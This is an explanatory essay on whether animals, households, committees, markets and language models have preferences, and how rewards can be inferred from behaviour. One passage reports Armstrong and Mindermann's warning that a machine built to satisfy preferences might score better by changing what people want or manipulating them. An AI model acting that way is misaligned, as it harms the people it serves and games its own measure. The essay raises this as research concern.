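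Sterelny could answer that fear is also a drive and might keep the animal off the open ground without any calculation. Separate drives work well if there are only a few to balance. But 5 possible actions make 10 pairs that might conflict, and 20 make 190, so a separate rule for every conflict becomes unwieldy, while a common scale needs only one value for each action. Spurrett's argument is therefore stronger for animals that can do many different things than for a worm that mostly has to decide how far to swing its head. In both cases, the argument shows why a common scale would be useful, which is only indirect evidence that animals have one.

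The choice experiments are inconclusive because most offered goods that serve similar needs. A monkey that trades blackcurrant juice for grape juice, or a worm that divides its time between two kinds of bacteria, may be satisfying a single drive. Better evidence would come from animals that have to trade one need against another. The slime mould had to weigh food against light, and a decoy changed its choice. Kagel and Battalio's rats had to weigh food against water, and their behaviour broke down after sharp changes in the work required to get them. These results give some support to Sterelny, but an animal could also have a common scale and use it badly in conditions its ancestors never faced.

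## Do households, committees and firms have preferences of their own?

An animal settles its conflicting needs within one body, but a household, committee or firm must use some procedure to combine its members' rankings before it can act. If preference is a structure in behaviour, the group has preferences whenever its choices are ordered in the right way. But those choices may have no stable order, or an order that isn't the group's own.

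### One cycle, two mechanisms

In Guala's examples, a car buyer and a hiring committee can have the same circular preferences for different reasons. The buyer ranks three cars on comfort, speed and price, while the committee's three members each rank three candidates.

| Buyer's criterion | Cars, best first | Committee member | Candidates, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | X, Y, Z | First | Smith, Jones, Brown |
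| Speed | Z, X, Y | Second | Brown, Smith, Jones |
| Price | Y, Z, X | Third | Jones, Brown, Smith |

The buyer picks whichever of two cars wins on more criteria, so she prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. The committee votes on two candidates at a time, and the majority wins. Smith beats Jones with the votes of the first two members, Jones beats Brown with those of the first and third, and Brown beats Smith with those of the second and third. The two cycles are identical if X stands for Smith, Y for Jones and Z for Brown.

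The buyer's choices form a cycle because she counts wins, which is easier than deciding how much each criterion matters. Suppose she instead gives each car two points for a first place and one for a second, and counts comfort double. X then gets 5 points, Y gets 4 and Z gets 3, and the cycle disappears. The committee's cycle comes from the university's voting rule, not from members saving effort, since each of them has a complete and transitive ranking. They could remove the cycle by counting the first member's ranking double, but the other two would have to agree that her opinion matters more than theirs.

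An observer who saw only the two sets of choices couldn't tell which came from the buyer. This supports one part of the structural claim, that it doesn't matter what the chooser is made of.

The cycle also makes it hard to infer the committee's preferences from its appointment. If the committee votes on two candidates and then puts the winner against the third, the third candidate always wins. A chair who wants Brown only has to put Smith against Jones first. The committee will then appoint Brown, although two of its three members prefer Jones to Brown.

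### Whether a group can be counted on to have a ranking

Cycles needn't be common. If three members ranked three candidates at random, the votes would form a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible cases, or about 6%. The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether some better rule could avoid them altogether. In 1951 he proved that, with three or more options, no rule for combining members' rankings satisfies all of these conditions:

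- It turns every possible combination of members' rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking.
- If every member prefers x to y, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how the members rank those two.
- No member's preferences always prevail whatever the others want.

A group can always have a ranking if it gives up one of the other conditions. A points system, for example, never produces a cycle. Suppose two members rank Smith first, Jones second and Brown third, and the third ranks Jones first, Smith second and Brown third. With two points for a first place and one for a second, Smith beats Jones by 5 points to 4. If the third member then decides that Brown is better than Smith, Smith and Jones tie on 4 points each, although nobody has changed their mind about which of those two is better.

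Majority voting also produces a consistent ranking if the members are similar enough. Suppose the candidates can be lined up from the most theoretical to the most practical, and each member likes candidates less the further they are from her favourite. With an odd number of members, majority votes are then always transitive. The candidates in the table can't be lined up like this, because each of them is somebody's last choice. An investigator therefore can't assume that a group has a ranking just because all its members do.

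### Testing couples

Some groups have an orderly ranking that none of their members shares. In an example of Guala's, Vince prefers the mountains and Margie prefers the sea, so their family splits each holiday equally between the two. If they have £1,400 and a day costs £100 in either place, they spend seven days at the sea and seven in the mountains. If a day in the mountains goes up to £180, they spend five days in each. Both choices maximise a utility function equal to the number of days at the sea or the number in the mountains, whichever is smaller. But Vince on his own would go only to the mountains, and Margie only to the sea.

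Economists call a model that gives the whole household one ranking a unitary model. In 1988 Pierre-André Chiappori proposed a collective model instead, in which each member has a ranking and the household chooses efficiently. This means that no other affordable choice would be better for one member without being worse for another. A couple in this model maximises

U₁ + μU₂,

where μ is the second member's bargaining power. If μ stays the same, this sum is itself a utility function, so the couple will satisfy GARP. If μ changes, the couple may violate it.

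Suppose Vince drinks only coffee and Margie drinks only tea, and they have £10 a week for both. In the first week a packet of coffee costs £1 and a packet of tea £2. Vince controls £2 of the money and Margie £8, so they buy two packets of coffee and four of tea. In the second week the two prices are swapped, and so are Vince's and Margie's shares of the money, so they buy four packets of coffee and two of tea. The rat chose these same quantities of sugar water and plain water when it contradicted itself. The couple's combined choices are inconsistent, even though Vince and Margie each have a steady ranking.

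Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2009), in *Opening the Black Box of Intrahousehold Decision Making*, tested both models on Russian survey data from 1994 to 2003. The data included eight records for each household, covering 21 kinds of goods and services from bread to rent. All 108 people living alone satisfied GARP, but 31 of the 148 couples, or 21%, violated it.

For the collective model, they used a test from *The Collective Model of Household Consumption* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2007). When a couple buys one basket and could have afforded another, at least one partner must prefer the basket they bought. The couple passes if these preferences can be assigned to the partners in a way that never implies that both could have done better for the same money. All 148 couples passed.

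Small shifts in power were enough to explain the failures. Cherchye and colleagues also tried a version in which the partners controlled fixed, unequal shares of the budget but could swap shares between records. With shares of 45% and 55%, only one couple still failed, and with 40% and 60% none did.

The 117 couples who passed didn't have to be very consistent, because simulated couples who bought at random violated GARP only 13% of the time on average. The real couples failed more often than the random ones. If the test was about as hard for people living alone, random buying would have produced around 14 failures among them, but there were none. The contrast between single people and couples is therefore better evidence against the unitary model than the couples' results alone.

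The evidence for the collective model is weaker. With shares of 40% and 60%, the test rejected only 2% of random couples. A stricter version allowed the shares to change only where a couple's record would otherwise violate GARP. It rejected about 10% of random couples, and every real couple passed it if power could shift completely from one partner to the other. But for the 117 couples who had already satisfied GARP, the stricter version was the same as the original test, and they probably account for most of the 10%.

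### Attitudes the members do not have

Cherchye and colleagues adopt the collective model partly because they think individuals have preferences and households don't. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups have attitudes of their own, which needn't match what the members think about the same question.

Suppose a hiring committee must appoint Smith if he is good at research, good at teaching and able to start in September, and must otherwise leave the post empty. Its members judge him as follows:

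| Member | Good at research | Good at teaching | Can start in September | Should be hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes on every column, it will accept that Smith meets all three requirements and still refuse to hire him, which contradicts its own rule. It can avoid this by voting only on the requirements and accepting what follows from them. It then hires Smith although every member thinks it shouldn't, so it ranks hiring him above leaving the post empty, a preference that no member holds.

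A firm can get into the same position over several months. Its directors may agree in January to open a shop in Spain if demand is strong and rents are low, then vote on demand in March and on rents in June. If a majority says yes both times, the firm is committed to opening the shop even if most directors now oppose it. List and Pettit think a group that keeps its commitments consistent in this way can be an agent in its own right. According to Guala, List and Pettit defend a stronger functionalism than Dietrich and List do, because they judge groups only by how they behave. Dietrich and List leave room for features of the mind that can only be known from within.

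Guala adds that a committee's information can differ from what its members know. Committees sometimes have to exclude facts that are not in a candidate's file. If every member has heard that Smith is about to take another job, but the rules forbid them to consider it, the committee will act as if he were available. An observer inferring the committee's preferences must therefore know which facts it may consider, as well as what its members believe.

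A sceptic can reply that a group preference is just a convenient summary. Anyone who knows how the members judged each requirement and how the committee counts their votes doesn't need to mention the committee's preferences to work out that it will hire Smith. List and Pettit can accept this. They claim only that the members' views on hiring Smith aren't enough to predict what the committee will do, not that a group's attitudes are independent of its members. A person's preferences also depend on her neurons, but few people conclude that she has no preferences.

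The better the summary predicts what the group will do when its members change, the stronger the reason to treat it as more than convenient. Suppose a firm always rejects suppliers with poor safety records, even when they are cheaper, and continues to do so after all its directors and buyers have left. The firm's ranking of suppliers then predicts its choices better than a list of its employees' tastes would. No single household ranking can describe even the past purchases of the Russian couples who violated GARP, so the sceptic has a stronger case about them than about the firm.

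### Order from random traders

A group can also produce an orderly result that none of its members is trying to produce. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the people in a market experiment with programs that made random offers. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, explains that the programs combined Becker's idea of consumers who choose at random with an auction in which both buyers and sellers can make offers at any time.

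In the version that Sunder describes, the traders were computer programs. Six buyers each had a private value for each unit they could buy, and six sellers each had a private cost for each unit they could sell. A seller asked for a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bid a random amount between zero and its value. The programs had no memory and did not learn or try to increase their profits. They still achieved about 99% of the total gain that trade could have produced, virtually the same as human traders. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a software error that would explain this.

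A smaller market shows why the result is possible. Two buyers value an item at $100 and $70, and two sellers can each supply one, at costs of $40 and $80. The largest possible gain is $60, when the first buyer trades with the first seller and nobody else trades. If the second buyer trades with the first seller and the first buyer with the second seller, the gain is $30 + $20 = $50, or 83% of the maximum. Random offers make this second outcome less likely. Neither buyer is trying to get the better deal, but the first tends to get it because he bids $50 on average and the second only $35.

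Gode and Sunder called the limit on offers a budget constraint and credited the market's rules for its efficiency. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that a budget doesn't stop buyers from paying more than an item is worth to them. A buyer who values an item at $100 and has $150 can bid $150, and the organisers can't prevent it because they don't know what the item is worth to her. A program that never bids more than its value therefore avoids trading at a loss, which is a preference, though a very limited one. When Gode and Sunder removed the limit, the market became much less efficient. Sunder now describes the limit as a weak form of individual rationality.

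Other studies found the result less general than it first seemed. *Time Matters* (2021) reports that Dave Cliff showed that it holds only when supply and demand respond to price to a similar degree. Every trade in the original experiment also cancelled all outstanding offers, so the programs kept making new ones. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* found that without this feature, refusing to trade at a loss is no longer enough to make the market efficient. Gjerstad and Shachat found that prices also varied much more in the random market than in human ones, with a standard deviation of 8.53 in a typical trading period, against 1.70 with people. *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021) adds that the programs' profits were further than human traders' profits from the pattern economists would expect.

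Even with these limits, the experiment is a problem for anyone who infers a group's preferences from orderly results. The market behaves as if it wanted the largest possible total gain. If the experimenter changes the sellers' costs, different traders will tend to make deals, and the total may again come close to its new maximum. Guala attributes preferences to crabs because their behaviour shifts systematically with costs and benefits, and the market's behaviour does too. If he replied that a market isn't the kind of thing that makes decisions, he would have to explain why a committee is. One difference is that a committee has a procedure for comparing candidates, and its members act on the result, whereas nothing in the market compares total gains.

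## Can a goal be recovered from watching an agent act?

An observer would probably be wrong to think that a market wants the largest possible total gain, but an observer can also misjudge the goal of an agent that does have one. Even if we accept that a rat in a maze wants something, we still have to infer what that is from the turns it takes. Computer scientists have studied this problem closely because they would like machines to learn people's goals by watching them.

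A few standard terms describe an agent's situation. A state is whatever matters for what happens next, such as where a rat is. In each state the agent can take some actions, such as turning left or right. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, so it describes the agent's behaviour completely. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 one step in advance and 8.1 two steps in advance.

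In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward and the machine searches for a good policy. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the reverse problem, inverse reinforcement learning, in which the observer knows the policy and looks for the reward. They wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to give machines goals that are easier to demonstrate than to define in a formula, such as cleaning a table. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists had independently developed very similar methods for inferring preferences from a series of choices.

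The observer has to assume something about how the reward produces the behaviour. The simplest assumption is that the agent is optimal, so it always takes the best action. A more common one is that the agent is noisily optimal, so its choices follow the logit formula, with the total reward it can expect after each action in place of the action's utility.

Mistakes of this kind are informative. If sugar water, plain water and salt water are worth 3, 1 and 0 to a rat, an optimal rat always takes the sugar water, and the observer never learns how it ranks the other two. A noisy rat takes the three about 84%, 11% and 4% of the time, which reveals the whole ranking and the relative sizes of the gaps between their values.

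These methods can work well in practice. Rawat and Rust describe a 2024 study that used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Routes based on the inferred reward were 16–24% better on the study's measure of quality. But the inferred reward can produce good route recommendations even if other rewards also fit the trips.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

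Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best, and neither does adding the same amount to the reward for every step, provided the agent can't change the number of steps. The zero and unit of the reward are therefore arbitrary, as they are for cardinal utility.

A reward of zero everywhere is a more troublesome solution, because it makes every policy optimal. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, a 2026 paper, notes that this reward can explain the same behaviour as the true reward. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the zero reward, but the reward it selects may not be the agent's real one.

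Two reward functions can also produce the same behaviour in one environment and different behaviour in another. Suppose a rat starts in front of two doors. The left door leads to a hall where it can drink sugar water, and the right door leads to an empty yard. The rat gets a reward of 10 from the drink and nothing from anything else. With a discount factor of 0.9, going left is worth 9 and going right is worth 0. A second rat gets a reward of 9 from going through the left door and nothing from the drink. For this rat too, going left is worth 9 and going right is worth 0, so the two rats behave the same way.

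Ng and colleagues described the general pattern in 1999 and called it reward shaping. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state, and let γ be the discount factor. The reward

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (the average of Φ over the states that may come next) − Φ(s)

produces the same behaviour as R. Whatever the formula adds when the agent enters a state, it subtracts when the agent leaves, so no route gains an advantage over another. In the example, Φ is 10 in the hall and 0 everywhere else. The reward for going through the left door changes from 0 to 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the reward for the drink changes from 10 to 10 − 10 = 0.

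The two rats behave differently if the experimenter swaps the rooms behind the doors, because only the rat that wants the drink will learn to go right. In 2016 Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed that observing optimal behaviour in enough environments removes this kind of ambiguity. Rawat and Rust report a 2021 proof that two environments can be enough to identify the reward up to a constant, provided that actions have sufficiently different effects in each.

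An observer who can't change the environment needs some other source of information. A maze with ten junctions and two turns at each has twenty unknown rewards, but a rat's behaviour in it provides only ten independent numbers, the probability of turning left at each junction. One solution is to assume that the reward for one turn at each junction is known, which leaves ten unknowns. Rawat and Rust give the example of a 2026 study of serialised-fiction readers, which assumed that giving up on a story has a reward of zero. If such an assumption is wrong, the inferred reward will still fit the observed behaviour perfectly but may give wrong predictions when conditions change.

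Another solution is to assume that the reward depends only on the state and not on the action. This rules out the explanation that a rat simply likes going through the left door. Rawat and Rust describe a test of this approach on a simulated four-legged ant. After the experimenters disabled two of the ant's legs, a program that had only learned to imitate its movements failed completely, while one that used the inferred reward developed a new way of crawling. The proof that this method finds the right reward also assumes that an action taken in a given state always has the same outcome, which is rarely true outside a simulation.

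### What the theorems guarantee

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly how much ambiguity about an agent's reward the usual assumptions leave. If the agent is noisily optimal, its behaviour determines how its reward ranks every possible policy in the environment where it is observed. If it is perfectly optimal, its behaviour generally reveals only which policies are best. In both cases, an observer learns enough to act well by the agent's standards in the same environment.

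No such guarantee applies in a new environment, even one that is almost the same. Suppose a door leads to the hall 90% of the time and to the yard 10% of the time. One rat gets a reward of 10 for reaching the hall and nothing for the yard, so it expects 9 from the door. Another gets nothing for the hall and 90 for the yard, so it also expects 9. Both would be indifferent between the door and a sure reward of 9. If the experimenter changes the odds to 89% and 11%, the first rat expects 8.9 from the door and will take the sure reward, while the second expects 9.9 and will go through the door.

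Skalse and Abate prove that a reward learned in one environment can be as wrong as possible in another, even when the environments differ in only one state. This worst case depends on allowing odd rewards, like the 90 for an empty yard. An observer who knows enough about rats to exclude that reward will do better. Rawat and Rust also cite work showing that some predictions about new conditions are reliable even when the reward remains ambiguous.

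The observer may also have the wrong model of how the agent behaves. Skalse and Abate find that the usual model of noisy choice tolerates some errors. If the observer is wrong only about how noisy the agent is, the inferred ranking of policies is still correct. The best policies under the inferred reward are also correct whenever the agent takes the best action more often than any other, even if its mistakes don't follow the logit formula.

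Mistakes about the discount factor are more serious. Suppose a rat is indifferent between five sips now and ten sips one step later, because it counts a reward one step away at half its value. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will conclude that the ten sips are worth only about 5.6 sips to the rat when it gets them, mistaking its impatience for a weaker liking for the drink. Skalse and Abate show that even a small error about the discount factor, or about what the agent's actions do, can make the inferred reward very inaccurate.

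*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) explains that an algorithm can't distinguish two rewards if they would produce the same policy under its own model of behaviour. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove this limit, so some recent work aims for less than the exact reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers agents that respond to each other, where one fixed pair of policies may not contain enough information to recover the reward. It looks instead for a reward that leads to approximately the same best responses.

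### When the agent may be irrational

All these results assume that the observer knows roughly how well the agent pursues its goal. People often fail to do what is best by their own standards, and they fail in systematic ways that random noise doesn't describe. An observer may therefore have to infer how an agent makes decisions as well as what it wants.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour can't determine both an agent's reward and its planner, the procedure that turns the reward into a policy. The planner includes all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward explain the agent's behaviour if the planner, given that reward, produces the agent's policy. The paper assumes that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, including situations that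 never arise, so watching the agent in more environments can't help.

The basic proof uses a planner that produces a given policy whatever the reward is. Such a planner exists for every policy and can be paired with any reward to explain that policy, so every reward is compatible with every policy.

This matters to anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. Suppose an assistant has to open one of two doors for a rat that gets a reward of 1 from its favourite door and −1 from the other. If the assistant always opens the left door, the rat may end up 2 worse off than with its favourite. Tossing a coin leaves the rat 1 worse off on average, whichever door it prefers, and no other method has a better worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann use a more general result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, if the reward could be anything, every policy risks at least half the greatest possible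 loss.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. This rule doesn't exclude a planner that ignores its reward, even though such an explanation looks contrived.

Suppose a rat turns left at every junction of every maze. It wants sugar water, once learned to find it on the left, and has kept turning left out of habit since the experimenter moved the drink. At least three other explanations fit everything it does.

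| Planner | Reward | What this implies about the rat |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for turning left, 0 for turning right | It likes turning left and does what it likes |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for turning left, 0 for turning right | It dislikes turning left and always does what it likes least |
| Indifferent: turns left whatever the reward | 0 for everything | It wants nothing |
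| Forms habits and is slow to drop them | 1 for sugar water, 0 for everything else | It wants sugar water and keeps looking in the wrong place |

The first three rows are easy to describe, but the last requires explaining what sugar water is and how the rat learns and forgets. The greedy planner's reward is the trivial utility function again, and the anti-greedy planner resembles the mouse that always ran away from the cheese.

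Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour takes 1,000 binary digits. Running that explanation's planner on its reward produces the agent's policy, so the policy takes only a few more digits, perhaps 1,010 in total. Another ten might be enough to turn the policy into "do this whatever the reward" or "get a reward for doing this". Each of the first three explanations would then need at most about 1,020 digits, and the number of added digits would stay small however complicated the agent is.

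If we take any explanation that seems right, reverse the sign of every reward, and change the planner so that it treats high rewards as low ones, the predicted behaviour stays the same. The reversed explanation is only a few digits longer or shorter, so a preference for simplicity gives little help in deciding whether an agent wants something or its opposite.

### How much the proof shows

With starting weights like Oesterheld's, an explanation 20 binary digits longer than another can start out about a million times less likely. A preference for simplicity could therefore favour the true explanation if it is also the shortest. It may well be the shortest for a chess program that searches for winning moves. The shortest description of the program's moves is probably its goal and its search method, and a reward for "whatever this program would play" would have to include both.

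The proof shows only that the advantage can't exceed a small fixed number of digits. To conclude that simplicity favours the wrong explanation of human behaviour, Armstrong and Mindermann must also show that the true explanation is considerably more complex than the policy. They can't prove this, because they have no formal definition of a true or reasonable explanation. They use "reasonable" to mean compatible with human judgements about rationality, and argue that these judgements contain a lot of information that the policy doesn't.

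One of their examples is anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number influences a decision. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable explanation of someone's shopping would have to specify how much of each price was due to anchoring and how much to the person's tastes. It would also have to explain why anchoring seems to have a stronger effect for chocolate than for wine.

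People also disagree about what is rational. American and Indian participants in one study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choices were rational in Allais's gambles. The answers differed, and some people changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A full explanation of someone's behaviour would therefore depend partly on whose judgement of rationality it used.

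This evidence makes it plausible that a reasonable explanation needs extra information, but it doesn't show how much. People who disagree about Allais's gambles may still agree that someone who walks into a glass door didn't want to. The argument is even weaker for simpler agents, such as the chess program.

The result also depends on the language we use to write the programs. Somebody could invent a computer language in which the single digit 0 stands for the true explanation of your behaviour and every other explanation is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as finding the largest number in a list or reversing a sign. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition. The invented language wouldn't help an observer anyway, because they would have to know the true explanation already to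 choose it.

Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Measuring a program's running time doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would rule out all three simple explanations in the table, but not a combination that uses the greedy planner at half of the junctions and the indifferent planner at the rest. Such a combination can divide the complexity between planner and reward in whatever proportion the rule requires.

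### Assuming more about the planner

An observer can make progress by assuming that the agent makes only certain kinds of mistake. In 2015 Owain Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with biases such as shortsighted planning and giving immediate rewards too much weight. For example, a rat might choose between six sips after ten seconds and ten sips after twelve, and value each drink at the number of sips divided by one plus the delay in seconds. At the start, the ten sips are worth 10/13 = 0.77 and the six sips 6/11 = 0.55, so the rat prefers to wait for the larger drink. Ten seconds later, the six sips are worth 6 and the ten sips 10/3 = 3.3, so it prefers the smaller drink.

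An observer who assumes a constant discount factor can explain this reversal only by supposing that the rat made a mistake or changed its tastes. An observer who allows for this way of discounting can explain it with a single reward. But the behaviour also fits a rat that especially enjoys drinking immediately, so the observer needs some reason to call the rat's impatience a bias rather than part of what it wants. The true bias must also be among those the observer considers, and psychologists have named hundreds in people. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, though better models reduced the errors.

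*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) deals with a common mistake in which people showing a robot what to do neglect something that matters to them. For example, someone carrying a cup might concentrate on keeping it level and forget to keep it away from a laptop. The method estimates how carefully the person attends to each feature of the task, then requests another demonstration focused on a neglected feature. It assumes that the reward is the same in both demonstrations and that people attend closely to a feature when asked to. These assumptions are reasonable for cups and laptops, but the demonstrations alone can't prove them.

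Instead of choosing a list of biases, the observer can try to learn the planner from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning the planner and the reward in separate steps, but Skalse and Abate say the approach had serious practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that it also needs assumptions. The observer can start with a noisily rational planner and adjust it to fit the behaviour, which assumes that the agent is fairly close to rational. Or the observer can learn the planner from tasks where the reward is known, which assumes that the agent makes decisions in the same way when the reward is unknown.

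An observer who knows an agent's reward can use its behaviour to infer its beliefs or identify its mistakes. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players that assumed a server wants to win the game. This let the researchers infer what servers believed about how serve direction affects their chances. Similarly, an experimenter who knows that a rat is thirsty can treat a left turn as a mistake when the water is on the right side of the maze. Most observers would accept both assumptions, but they come from knowledge about tennis and thirst rather than from the serves or the turns.

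Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern which rewards are plausible and what counts as acting rationally. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. People regularly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation.

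Their argument shows that nobody could learn these assumptions from behaviour alone, but not that every such assumption is a value judgement. It is a biological fact that rats need water, although we still have to assume that a rat's goals are related to its needs. Lewis's principle of charity and Broome's rule for distinguishing outcomes would also count as normative assumptions.

The choice of assumption can matter in practice. Suppose a program shows people manipulative adverts and they buy the product. The program might infer that they like the product, but the purchases are equally consistent with the adverts having overridden what they wanted. More purchase data won't settle which is right, because the policy already includes what people do when manipulated. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a machine built to satisfy people's preferences might even score better by its own measure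 if it changed people so that they pursued something easier to provide.

### Looking inside the agent

The proof concerns behaviour, so evidence about how an agent works might provide what behaviour leaves out. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a hypothetical poker game between Alice and Bob. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. This is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and judge from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and judge from his confidence that he will.

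Suppose we could read the procedure Alice follows. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Both versions lead to the same action here, but it seems obvious that Alice wants money in the first and wants Bob to win in the second.

This conclusion relies on the labels in the procedure. We have to establish that a variable called "chance of winning" represents Alice's chance of winning, and a brain contains no labels. An experimenter could look for evidence by changing the cards or Bob's manner and recording which internal variables change with them. A functionalist needs the same kind of evidence to decide whether a state plays the role of a preference.

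Even a correctly labelled procedure can be interpreted in more than one way. An observer could insist that the second Alice wants money but perversely calls when she expects to lose, as in the anti-greedy explanation. This is harder to believe if Alice has a separate variable for how much she wants Bob to win, and changing it also changes how she treats him away from the table. But the observer would still be assuming that a variable guiding so many of her actions represents what she wants rather than what she wants to avoid.

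## Do language models have stable preferences?

A language model is a program trained to predict the next word of a text and then, usually, to follow instructions. Unlike a rat, it can describe its own preferences, but if it writes that it prefers tea to coffee, it may only be repeating something people often write. Researchers therefore mostly study a model's preferences the way they study a rat's, by offering options and recording which one it picks.

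The comparison isn't exact, because a rat that presses a lever gets a drink, while a model that picks a parrot over a horse is only choosing between descriptions and gets neither animal. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) therefore call such answers "stated preferences", although they have the form of choices. This raises the questions of whether a model's choices fit a single ranking and whether that ranking affects anything else the model does.

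### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Mazeika and colleagues collected 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed each model two descriptions at a time, labelled A and B, asked which it would prefer, and told it to reply with only the letter. They tested 18 open-source and five proprietary models.

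Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so the researchers used an algorithm to select the most informative pairs. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applied the same method to 144 education scenarios but covered every pair ten times, which took 102,960 queries.

A model may change its answer when the options swap places, so Mazeika and colleagues used both orders and combined the answers. If a model always replies "A", it picks each option half the time, and the method records indifference. The researchers then fitted a random utility model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and its own amount of noise σ(x):

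P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)).

The function Φ uses the normal bell curve to turn a number into a probability, so 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes 84%. Suppose a parrot has an average utility of 1, a horse has 0.5, and both have noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Dividing the gap of 0.5 by about 0.71 and applying Φ gives 76%, so the model picks the parrot 76% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues tested transitivity by drawing random sets of three outcomes and estimating how often a model's choices formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model that chose at random within each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of the sets, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. The estimate for the largest models was below 1%. Larger models also had more definite preferences, which were more consistent when the order of the options was swapped.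 They conclude that language models develop value systems, and that these become more coherent as the models grow.

The low rate of circles shows that the large models weren't answering at random, but it also reflects how varied the outcomes were. Hardly any chooser would put a 10% fall in global poverty, one of the outcomes, in a circle with a parrot and a horse, so many of the sets were probably easy to order.

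A sceptic could also say that the models are imitating people, most of whom would rank the fall in poverty above the horse. Mazeika and colleagues reply that if models were repeating unrelated opinions, their answers wouldn't fit one utility function so well. This is a good argument against scattered biases, but the answers of a model that imitated one consistent speaker would also fit. A ranking learned from other people's words could still be a preference, since children also pick up preferences from the people around them. A better test is whether the ranking guides the model when nobody is asking for its opinion.

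### Choosing between portfolios

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) studied a much narrower kind of choice. They asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, which measures how much the return may vary. Each model had to answer immediately with the letter A or B, a single token (the unit of text a model produces at each step).

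A language model gives every possible token i a score u(i), called a logit, and then picks one at random with probability

P(i) = e^(u(i)/τ) / Σ e^(u(j)/τ),

where the sum covers all tokens. The temperature, τ, controls how random the choice is. With two options and a temperature of 1, this is the logit formula for random utility, with scores in place of utilities. Anyone can inspect the internal numbers of an open-weight model, so Buchanan and Foster could read the scores of seven of their models directly.

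Every language model that picks tokens this way matches the formula, so the match doesn't show that the models have preferences. The scores within one prompt always form a ranking, so the test is whether rankings from separate prompts agree. The table gives three of Buchanan and Foster's measures for five of the models, and a perfect score on each is 1.

| Model | Transitivity | Treating identical options alike | Ignoring a worse third option |
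|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |

The transitivity test uses only cases in which a model favours portfolio X over Y and Y over Z, so a model choosing at random would score 0.5. Eleven of the 12 models scored at least 0.957. Every model also favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk whenever one was available.

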